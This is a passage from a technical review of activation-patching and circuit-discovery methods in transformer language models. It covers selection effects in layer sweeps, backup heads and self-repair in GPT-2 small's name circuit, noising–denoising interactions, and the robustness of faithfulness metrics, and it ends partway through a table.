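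In a real model, the outcomes for different layer pairs are correlated. The residual stream is a running sum, so the states in layers 50 and 51 are similar, and copying either one into layer 20 will often give the same answer. If the 3,160 pairs formed 126 independent groups of about 25, with the pairs in each group succeeding or failing together, the chance of at least one success would fall from 96% to about 12%. If all the pairs succeeded or failed together, it would be 0.1%. The average number of successful pairs per question is 3.16 in every case, but stronger correlation concentrates the successes on fewer questions.

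The calculation doesn't show that chance explains the results in the table. The number of pairs alone doesn't predict the success rates, since LLaMA 2 13B has more pairs than LLaMA 2 7B but a lower rate at both positions. The successful pairs also form a pattern at the end of the prompt in LLaMA 2 13B, where back-patching worked best from upper layers into lower ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But states from distant layers differ the most, so these patches disturb the model more, and a random disturbance might produce a similar pattern.

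### Controls for a search

A researcher can test a fixed pair of layers by splitting the questions into two halves, choosing the pair that corrects the most questions in one half, and measuring its success in the other. Using separate questions for the measurement keeps lucky corrections in the first half from inflating the result. The result estimates how well the pair works on new questions, but it doesn't show that the copied information caused the corrections.

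Random-source controls measure how often patching corrects an answer regardless of what the copied state contains. They replace that state with one from an unrelated question, or with a random vector of the same length. The control needs the same number of attempts as the real patch, because testing only the layer pair that worked best would compare a single control attempt with the best of 3,160 real ones. If a full sweep corrected 58% of questions with the real states and 50% with unrelated ones, the content of the states would account for only about 8 percentage points. Repeating the whole sweep also preserves the dependence between neighbouring layers, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate it.

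Researchers who test each pair for statistical significance can apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 3,160 pairs, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.000016. The correction limits false positives even when the tests depend on one another, though it is then stricter than necessary. In the example with a 0.1% chance of success, a pair would need to correct at least 7 of the 595 questions to pass, compared with 3 without the correction. A pair that corrected 5% of the questions would pass easily.

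A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover the choices the researcher made. Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied one when comparing Patchscopes with probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's states, across 12 tasks. For each source layer, they counted a patch as correct if any target layer worked, while the probe made only one prediction. Correcting for the 12 tasks does not remove the advantage Patchscopes gets from trying several target layers.

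*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) combines two of these controls in a study of words whose stated definitions conflict with their usual meanings. It uses a sweep to choose the patch's layer and site, then checks the choice on 200 held-out splits of the data. It also patches in activations from different items, 50 times per model, and in all five models the real patch scored higher than all 50 of these control patches. If the real patch were no different from the controls, it would score highest in a given model about 2% of the time (1 in 51).

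### Later sweeps over layers

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, applied back-patching to vision-language models, which are often less accurate when a question comes with an image than with equivalent text. They found that in later layers, the states at image positions become more like those for text, and they copied these later states back into earlier layers at all image positions at once. They chose one setting for each model and task, whereas Biran and colleagues chose one for each question. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average across three models and five tasks, closing about 32% of the gap between images and text.

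This is stronger evidence than finding a different pair for every question, but choosing the best of many settings could still explain the smaller gains. For a 28-layer model, the ranges in the paper allow 195 layer pairs, or 585 settings with its three window sizes. The paper does not describe testing the winning setting on separate prompts. In Qwen2-VL, the gain of 2.1 points on judging the mood of a scene is about five of 245 images. The 17.8-point gain on the same task in Pixtral, about 44 images, is much harder to attribute to luck.

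To control for the extra computation, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions of the prompts and found smaller gains than with images in roughly 79% of cases. They compared results across layer pairs, not just the best-performing ones. However, the text versions often had less room to improve. On arithmetic, for example, Qwen2-VL already scored 99.2% with text, compared with 67.6% with images. Repeating the back-patch usually lowered accuracy, which they attribute to states moving further from those the model normally produces.

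*Auto-Patching* (Jan, Tahory and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed layer pair and found a much smaller benefit than the best-of-sweep figures suggest. It copied states from layer 15 to layer 8 of LLaMA 2 7B, at positions chosen by a trained classifier. On 1,024 two-step questions, accuracy rose from 18.45% to 23.63%, compared with 27.44% for step-by-step prompting. The net gain equals about 6% of the questions the model had got wrong, whereas Biran and colleagues corrected 41–42% in the same model.

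The two figures are not directly comparable, because Biran and colleagues used only questions whose separate steps the model could answer. The 6% may also be too high, since Jan and colleagues appear to have tested the method on the same questions that supplied the classifier's training data. The classifier chose all but one or two positions, and those it left out were usually the start of the prompt or a full stop. *Back Attention* (2025) builds a similar route into the model by letting lower layers read the states of higher ones, and reports better accuracy across five datasets and four models.

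Moving a state to an earlier layer does not always help. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) studies how audio models recall sounds from earlier in a conversation. It takes a state from a successful example, at the layer where a probe works best, and inserts it into a failed one. In the two models tested at several depths, inserting the state eight layers lower improved accuracy by at most 7 points. The paper concludes that the recoverable information lies in the middle and upper layers. But the experiment varied only the layer where the state was inserted, not the layer it came from, so the early layers may have been unable to use it.

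### What a maximum over many patches can show

The same selection problem arises when source and target layers match but the search covers many tokens. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had two models solve 1,319 school maths problems step by step. They copied the state at each generated token, in about half the layers, into a run where the prompt asked only for the answer. At least one patch gave the right answer for 99.5% of problems in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Individual patches succeeded much less often, averaging between 18% and 35% depending on the layer.

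When random vectors of the same length replaced the states behind successful patches, 20.7% of these patches still worked. If a problem had 20 successful patches and each random replacement worked independently at that rate, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. The random successes may instead cluster on problems the models could answer without help. Only a full sweep with random vectors would show how much of the 99% figure depends on the copied information.

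The result for a fixed location is more convincing. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, patching at one combination of layer and relative token position corrected 71% or 80% of problems, depending on the answer length allowed, while the model's accuracy without patching was 8.7%. Much of this effect may come from the model reasoning despite being told to give only the answer. Patches that led it to write out full reasoning succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those that produced only a final answer. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), tested only three late layers per model to limit computation, and recorded whether each patch succeeded.

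*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) reports the largest effect found in a search instead of the share of successes. The experiment makes a model continue the same prompt with two different next tokens, then patches states from one continuation into the other. The score is the fraction of the difference between their output distributions that the patch removes, clipped to between 0 and 1. Khadangi searched every layer at several positions, took the highest score for each prompt, and averaged these over four or eight prompts per model. The average was 1.000 in seven of the eight models and 0.985 in the other.

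Khadangi interprets the maximum as evidence that a strong causal route exists, not that every layer contributes equally. The scores for individual layers are consistent with this, since they were concentrated in the early layers and approached zero near the end of the model. Even finding a strong route may reveal little about the model, because if the search included the position of the changed token, patching its state at the input to the first layer would make the two runs identical and guarantee a score of 1.

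High scores in every layer can also indicate an error. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) describes a patching program that used the wrong layer index for one model, StableLM-2. The program inserted nearly final states into every layer, and the recovery fraction was above 1 at every layer.

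## What the GPT-2 name circuit left out

Every class of head in the name circuit has several members that do much the same job. Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers they had found in GPT-2 small (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) all at once, to check that their search had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although these heads copy the answer to the output and the model should have failed without them.

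### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues then repeated path patching to the logits with the name movers still ablated. Heads that had previously contributed slightly now contributed most of the logit difference. The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it.

The researchers added eight heads to the circuit as backup name movers, choosing those outside the other classes whose direct effect exceeded 2% after the ablation, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend and copy as the name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, and 11.2 favours the subject, which is the wrong answer.

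A sweep that patches one head at a time is poorly suited to finding backup heads, because they can have little effect while the name movers work. It can also understate the importance of a name mover when other heads compensate for its loss.

### The completeness test

On its own, the finished circuit has a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56, which gives the 87% figure. Wang and colleagues also built a smaller circuit from 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three "fuzzy" heads. Its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the model's, so it would rank above the finished circuit on faithfulness alone.

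Completeness distinguishes the two circuits better. The incompleteness score, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|, is the gap in average logit difference between the circuit C and the model M after the researchers remove the same heads K from both.

If K is the three name movers, the score is large because the smaller circuit has no heads left to copy the name, while the full model loses only 5%.

Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways. With random sets and with whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model. The third way was a greedy search, which builds K one head at a time by drawing ten of the remaining heads at random and adding the one that scores highest. It found sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). At that score, the circuit and the model differ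 almost as much as a model that solves the task differs from one with no preference between the names. The greedy search found similarly high scores for the 13-head circuit.

The sets reveal little about what is missing. One contains name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous token head 2.2. Most of the others also mix several classes of heads, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

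An exhaustive test would check every subset of the circuit's 26 heads. There are 2²⁶, or 67,108,864, subsets, and each needs one run of the circuit and one of the model for every prompt. With 100 prompts, that is 13.4 billion forward passes, which would take more than four years at 100 passes per second. The greedy search checks a tiny fraction of the subsets, so 3.09 is a lower bound on the worst case. The search may also have maximised the wrong quantity. The main text describes it as maximising the gap between circuit and model, but the algorithm in the appendix adds the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own logit difference.

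Sampling also makes the score unstable. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran ACDC with five random seeds and scored the resulting circuits on random sets of heads. With five sets per circuit, the average score was 1.1 and the standard deviation was 1.6. With 30 sets, the standard deviation was still 0.6. They prefer a test that removes the whole circuit and measures how much the output changes. Its standard deviation was 0.13, and it needs no sampling, but it covers only one of the possible removals.

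Wang and colleagues also checked that every head belonged in the circuit. A head passed if, after they had removed some set of other heads, removing it too changed the logit difference by at least 1%. All 26 passed, some narrowly. Removing 9.0 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, but only after they had removed the other name movers and the negative heads. Name mover 9.6 passed because removing it after 9.9 and 10.0 unexpectedly raised the logit difference, from 1.91 to 2.11, and the test counts changes in either direction.

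### What noising and denoising each miss

Logic gates show why single patches miss some parts. Suppose a component receives signals from two heads, A and B. Both signals are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the component's output determines the behaviour. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both signals are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. An ADDER outputs the sum of the signals. The table gives the output in the two unpatched runs and in the two runs that patch only A.

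| Gate | Clean run | Clean run, A noised | Corrupted run, A denoised | Corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, noising a single input misses the OR gate, and denoising a single input misses the AND gate.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare a later head that depends on an earlier one to an AND gate, and redundant heads, such as the backup name movers, to an OR gate. The name circuit contains both structures, so neither noising nor denoising one head at a time can find all of it.

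Aaron Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* relates the OR case to overdetermination, an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Suppose two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it. Removing just one stone would not have saved the window, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. In the related case of preemption, one stone breaks the window before the other arrives. A backup head that acts only when the name movers fail resembles the later stone.

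### Counting joint patches

Noising can find an OR gate if the researcher patches both inputs together. The number of possible joint patches grows quickly with the number of heads in each. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small,

pairs = 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296

triples = 144 × 143 × 142 / 6 = 487,344

The table gives the cost of trying them all on 1,000 prompt pairs, at 100 forward passes per second.

| Heads patched together | Combinations | Forward passes | Time |
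|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 144,000 | 24 minutes |
| 2 | 10,296 | 10.3 million | 29 hours |
| 3 | 487,344 | 487 million | 56 days |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | 17.2 billion | 5.4 years |

The three name movers are one of 487,344 possible triples of attention heads. Measuring what a backup head does while all three are ablated requires patching four heads together. Wang and colleagues avoided searching through these combinations because they had already grouped the name movers by function, so they needed only one joint ablation and a sweep over the remaining 141 heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that this approach depends on knowing what the components do, does not scale, and is no longer standard practice.

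Patching just two components together can reveal effects that single patches miss. In the greater-than task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the average logit of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones. Ablating MLP 1 lowered this difference by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 sum of the separate effects. The two MLPs partly compensate for each other, so scoring them separately understates how much the model depends on the pair.

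### Sorting edges into gates

Chen and colleagues avoid joint patches by running a circuit search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They treat edges found only by noising as parts of AND gates, edges found only by denoising as parts of OR gates, and edges found by both as parts of ADDERs. This adds roughly the compute of a second search, however many heads the model has.

Removing one or two edges into the same receiver tested the gate labels on the name task in GPT-2 small. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDERs, removing two did considerably more damage than removing one. The gates were also consistent with the known classes of head, since OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, while AND gates joined heads with different functions.

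Combining the two searches produced more complete circuits with ACDC, EAP and edge pruning. On the name task, the greater-than task and a test of pronoun agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves"), removing a combined circuit from the model damaged performance more than removing a noising-only circuit with the same number of edges. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds and were about as faithful.

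The labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits about the same number of edges, but an edge just inside one cut-off and just outside the other can still get the wrong label. They also acknowledge that comparing the two circuits can't identify XOR gates. In the table above, both patches change the XOR gate's output, so its edges would count as parts of an ADDER.

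Both searches would miss some gates. Suppose a component responds when at least two of its three inputs are active. Noising one input leaves two active, so the output doesn't change. Denoising one input in the corrupted run leaves the other two inactive, so the output still doesn't change. Only patching two inputs together would change the output.

### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may contribute to it in GPT-2 small.

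The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts and compared two measures for each layer. A layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the model's top token. Its total effect is the amount that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because the replacement also disrupts later layers that use the output.

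When the researchers ablated one attention layer, later layers partly compensated. A later attention layer often contributed more to the top token's logit, and late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that added 1.0 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3.

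Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so ablating a helpful head made the correct token more likely.

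Part of this repair involves no other head or MLP. The final layer norm divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so S falls to S′ and the division amplifies everything that remains. If no later component responds, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

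where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has made up more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer norm offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is strongest, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the stream most, or freezing the layer norm during a patch.

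Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and have less to cancel when that output is removed. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

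The backup name movers may be ordinary name movers that aren't needed on this task. Rushing and Nanda observed them moving names in other text. When they replaced the backup heads' input with the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began moving names on this task too. One explanation is that the first capable head to detect an unfinished task does it and leaves a signal that the task is done. Rushing and Nanda call this explanation speculative, and note that previous token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in the same way.

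Self-repair is usually incomplete, which limits how much it distorts circuit searches. A component with a very large effect will still stand out when self-repair hides 70% of that effect. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be missed, particularly when the amount of repair differs between them.

### The four runs behind a noising score

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues published in June 2026, gives a general account of how other components affect a score. Take one head, a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′. Let Y(s, h) be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt s and the head has its activation from prompt h. There are four possible runs: the two unpatched ones, Y(x, x) and Y(x′, x′), the noising run Y(x, x′), and the denoising run Y(x′, x). With signs chosen so that a helpful head scores above zero,

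noising effect = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′)

pure indirect effect = Y(x′, x) − Y(x′, x′)

Both formulas compare the head's clean activation with its corrupted one. The first does so while the rest of the model processes the clean prompt, and the second while it processes the corrupted prompt, so the pure indirect effect is the denoising score. Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction:

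interaction = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′) − Y(x′, x) + Y(x′, x′)

It follows that

noising effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

The equation holds by definition for any model, but the size of the interaction has to be measured. The interaction is the part of the head's effect that depends on the state of everything else.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 name prompts, with three-name prompts as the corrupted versions. For name mover 9.9, they measured a pure indirect effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, which leaves a noising effect of 0.294. If the unpatched logit differences were 3.5 and 0, the four runs would be as follows.

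| Rest of the model | Clean activation in 9.9 | Corrupted activation in 9.9 | Effect of 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 3.500 | 3.206 | 0.294 |
| Corrupted prompt | 2.575 | 0 | 2.575 |

Patching the clean output of head 9.9 into the corrupted run restores more of the logit difference than patching any other head, which ranks it first of the 144 heads by pure indirect effect. Corrupting its output in the clean run reduces the logit difference only slightly, because other heads compensate for most of the loss, and it ranks 12th by noising effect.

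The change is even greater for head 9.6, which falls from second to 142nd. Its noising effect is −0.473, so corrupting it makes the model better at the task. This name mover would have looked harmful in an ordinary noising sweep. Wang and colleagues identified it as helpful because they used path patching, which froze the other heads and measured only the head's direct contribution.

### When the interaction vanishes

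For the gates in the earlier table, the interaction is +1 for AND, −1 for OR, 0 for ADDER and −2 for XOR. It is 0 for the ADDER because each input contributes the same amount whatever the other's value.

For a real model, let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts. Let δ_B be the change in everything that reaches the residual stream by going around the component, including the outputs of other heads in its layer. Then

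interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output, which measures how curved the rest of the network is between the four runs. The interaction is zero if either change is zero. It is also zero if the two changes have separate effects that simply add up, as they do in a linear network.

For a one-dimensional example, let the output be 2m + 3b + 4mb, where m comes from the component and b from the rest of the model. If the corrupted prompt moves both from 1 to 0, the interaction is 4. If it moves m only to 0.5 and b still moves to 0, the interaction is 2. Without the 4mb term, the interaction is zero for any prompts.

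Closely matched prompts should therefore give similar noising and denoising rankings. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings of all attention heads using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
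| Names, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, start year ending in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Names, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Names, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, start year ending in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The last two rows show the lowest values for those tasks in a comparison that also included Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In these cases, a head's rank under noising gives almost no information about its rank under denoising.

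Compiled transformers, which researchers build from known programs to test search methods, mostly don't have this problem. Of 129 such models, 99 had no measurable interaction for any component or input. Compiled models usually keep each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the effects of different components add. A search method that does well on compiled models may therefore do much worse on a trained one.

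### Removing every head costs less than removing the circuit

Patching several components together adds another kind of interaction. For two components A and B,

joint noising effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction is how much either component's effect changes once the other is ablated. Its sign is opposite to that of the single-component interaction. Noising either input of an AND gate changes the output by 1, and noising both also changes it by 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. For an OR gate, noising one input changes nothing and noising both changes the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

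The same equation applies to groups of heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 circuit heads, then the other 118, and then all 144.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The first two effects add up to 6.19, so the cross-interaction is about −2.5. With the circuit intact, ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they support the right name. Once the circuit is ablated, ablating them too raises the logit difference by about 1.1, so they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. If the clean logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported, the model without its circuit gives "John" a logit about 1.2 higher than the right name's, and the model without any heads gives the two names nearly equal logits. Ablating all the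 heads lowered the logit difference by less than ablating the circuit did on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

This also exposes a weakness in testing completeness by removing the whole circuit. The other 118 heads affect the answer with or without the circuit, but the test would make the circuit appear more than complete, because removing its 26 heads lowers the logit difference more than removing every head in the model.

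### Which heads each score hides

Removing the interaction and ranking heads by their pure indirect effects recovers some heads but hides others.

| Head | Class | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Pure rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
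| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |

Noising understates the heads that copy names. The four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by pure indirect effect, but between 15th and 128th by noising effect. The pure indirect effect, by contrast, understates the heads that detect the repeated name. Noising places all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, while the pure ranking places only 5.5 of them there. These heads matter only in combination, and restoring one of them in a run with three unrelated names leaves the heads it works with corrupted.

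Choosing more similar prompts doesn't solve the problem either. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the interactions nearly disappear and the two rankings almost agree, partly because this comparison no longer tests how the model detects a repeated name. All four induction heads drop out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with three-name prompts.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend keeping the interaction and reporting it as a diagnostic. This takes two patched runs per head instead of one, plus the two unpatched runs, for a total of 290 runs per prompt pair in GPT-2 small. A large interaction is a sign that a head's rank depends on the state of other components and that joint patches might change the conclusion.

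It doesn't identify which joint patches to try. The four backup heads that resemble name movers all have negative interactions, as redundant heads would, but three of them (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect with or without the name movers. Head 10.2 has an interaction of only −0.07, yet its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated. The same ablation switches head 11.2 from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24). The negative name mover 10.7 changes more than any of the eight backup heads, from −1.25 to 0.27. Much of the model's resilience may therefore come from a head that stops opposing the answer.

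The sign of the interaction is also ambiguous. It is positive both for the induction heads, which help only when the S-inhibition heads are working, and for the negative name movers, which do more harm when the S-inhibition heads are working. Pairwise patches distinguish the two cases, because the cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads are negative for the induction heads and positive for the negative name movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could interpret these patterns because Wang and colleagues had already classified the heads by hand. In a model without such labels, a researcher would have no independent way to check what the interaction scores mean.

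## Re-scoring published circuits under other settings

Wang and colleagues reported that their 26 heads keep 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the name task. That figure depends on how they ran the test as well as on which heads they chose. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the same circuit but changed the test, and under one alternative the average score rose to nearly 150%.

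They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same set of choices. The studies differed in the size of the components, whether the researchers ablated components or edges, the replacement values, how token positions were treated, the direction of the patch, and whether the researchers patched the circuit or everything outside it.

### Three circuits under different ablations

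Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating heads. Overwriting every head outside the circuit leaves all the connections between the remaining heads in place, including some that aren't in the circuit, such as those that run directly from the previous token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated every edge outside the circuit instead, the average score was close to 150%, according to their LessWrong post *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*.

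The replacement values also affect the score. Scores were lower when the values came from a single three-name prompt than when they were averages over many, although the difference was statistically clear only for heads. Averaging over more prompts raised the score, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the published 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over so few prompts still carries traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers. Scores were also higher when the subject came before the indirect object, and lower when the test ignored the token positions the circuit specifies.

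The published metric for the docstring circuit is the share of prompts on which the correct argument name has the highest logit. The circuit scored 58%, which looks like a near match for the full model's 56%. Ablating edges with values from another prompt gave a much lower score, while ablating them with averages gave a higher one. Separating token positions sharply lowered the score, the opposite of its effect on the name circuit. The docstring circuit's heads therefore seem to be needed at positions that the published circuit leaves out.

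The third circuit, from Pythia 2.8B, identifies which of three sports a named athlete plays. Its accuracy was 0% with values from another prompt, far below its accuracy with averages. The other prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so its activations favour a wrong answer. The same bias appears when the entire model is ablated, with accuracy at the chance level of about 33% with averages and 0% with values from another prompt. The original study aimed to find where the model recalls the sport, not to isolate a complete circuit, so the result doesn't refute it. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with either kind of value.

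Testing components instead of edges can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests of circuits in Pythia models. The first kept only the edges the search had selected. The second kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In the name circuit, however, the extra edges lowered the score.

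### Scores above 100%

A score above 100% means that the circuit alone produces a larger logit difference in favour of the right answer than the full model does. This can happen when the ablation removes parts that lower the logit difference. Suppose some heads add 5 to the logit difference and others subtract 2, so the model's total is 3. A circuit with only the heads that add to it scores 5/3, or 167%. Mechanistic Validity's *D02 — Logit Diff Recovery*, a guide to the metric, interprets scores above 110% this way. The name circuit includes the negative name movers, but an edge-level test can still cut off some of their inputs.

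*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%, for a circuit in Pythia-70M that processes one kind of ambiguous sentence. Such a circuit describes the model poorly, even though it does the task better than the full model. If the aim is to match the model, the target is 100%, and a score of 150% is as far from it as a score of 50%.

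### How averaging changes a percentage

Very high percentages can also come from dividing by a small number. In this invented example, the logit difference changes a lot between the clean and corrupted versions of one prompt but barely changes for the other.

| | Clean-to-corrupted gap | Amount the circuit restores | Percentage | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% | −1.0 |
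| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% | +0.4 |
| Total | 4.1 | 3.5 | 85% | −0.6 |

The circuit appears to greatly outperform the model when judged by the mean of the two percentages (287.5%), but to fall slightly short when judged by the percentage of the totals (about 85%). Prompt 2 causes this discrepancy, even though it has the smaller error.

Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% from averages over all prompts, which is equivalent to using totals. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, the result was substantially higher. Some individual prompts scored over 10,000%.

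Their post calls the average of per-prompt percentages the more natural metric, but prompts on which the model has almost no preference can dominate it. A footnote in the post points out that totals can nearly cancel if the model's gap is positive on some prompts and negative on others. With gaps of 1.0 and −0.9 and a circuit that gives 1.0 on both, the percentage of the totals is 2.0/0.1, or 2,000%, while the mean of the percentages is about −6%. Neither figure shows that the circuit matches the model exactly on one prompt and gives the opposite answer on the other.

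Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that this variation between prompts is mostly harmless. They found that the worst scores tend to occur on prompts where the model's own effect is small, so the scores reflect the definition of the metric more than a defect in the circuit. That can explain the most extreme scores. For example, if the model's gap is 0.01 and the circuit restores 1.0, the score is 10,000%. However, Miller and colleagues also found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, a spread that a few prompts with tiny gaps would not produce.

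A better report would give the average logit differences of the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model, along with the percentage of the totals. The fully ablated model's score is needed because some researchers, including Arora and colleagues, subtract it from the other two before calculating the percentage. If the three averages are 3.5, 3.0 and 1.0, the circuit scores 3.0/3.5, or 86%, without the subtraction and 2.0/2.5, or 80%, with it.

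The report should also include the error on each prompt, measured in logits. In the table, the average error is −0.3 but the average absolute error is 0.7, because a shortfall on one prompt partly offsets an excess on the other. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure, |F(M) − F(C)|, allows the same cancellation because it averages over prompts before taking the difference. If a researcher reports per-prompt percentages, a median and a range are more informative than a mean, and prompts with gaps near zero should be counted separately.

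### Statistical tests of six circuits

A percentage doesn't show how a circuit compares with an arbitrary set of edges. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned claims about circuits into statistical tests, some of which make this comparison. They applied the tests to two compiled transformers and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, including an induction circuit in a small model.

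Three of the tests set a strict standard:

- **Equivalence:** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. The tolerance was 10 percentage points, so the circuit should win on 40–60% of prompts.
- **Independence:** After the researchers ablate the circuit, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** Removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

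| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
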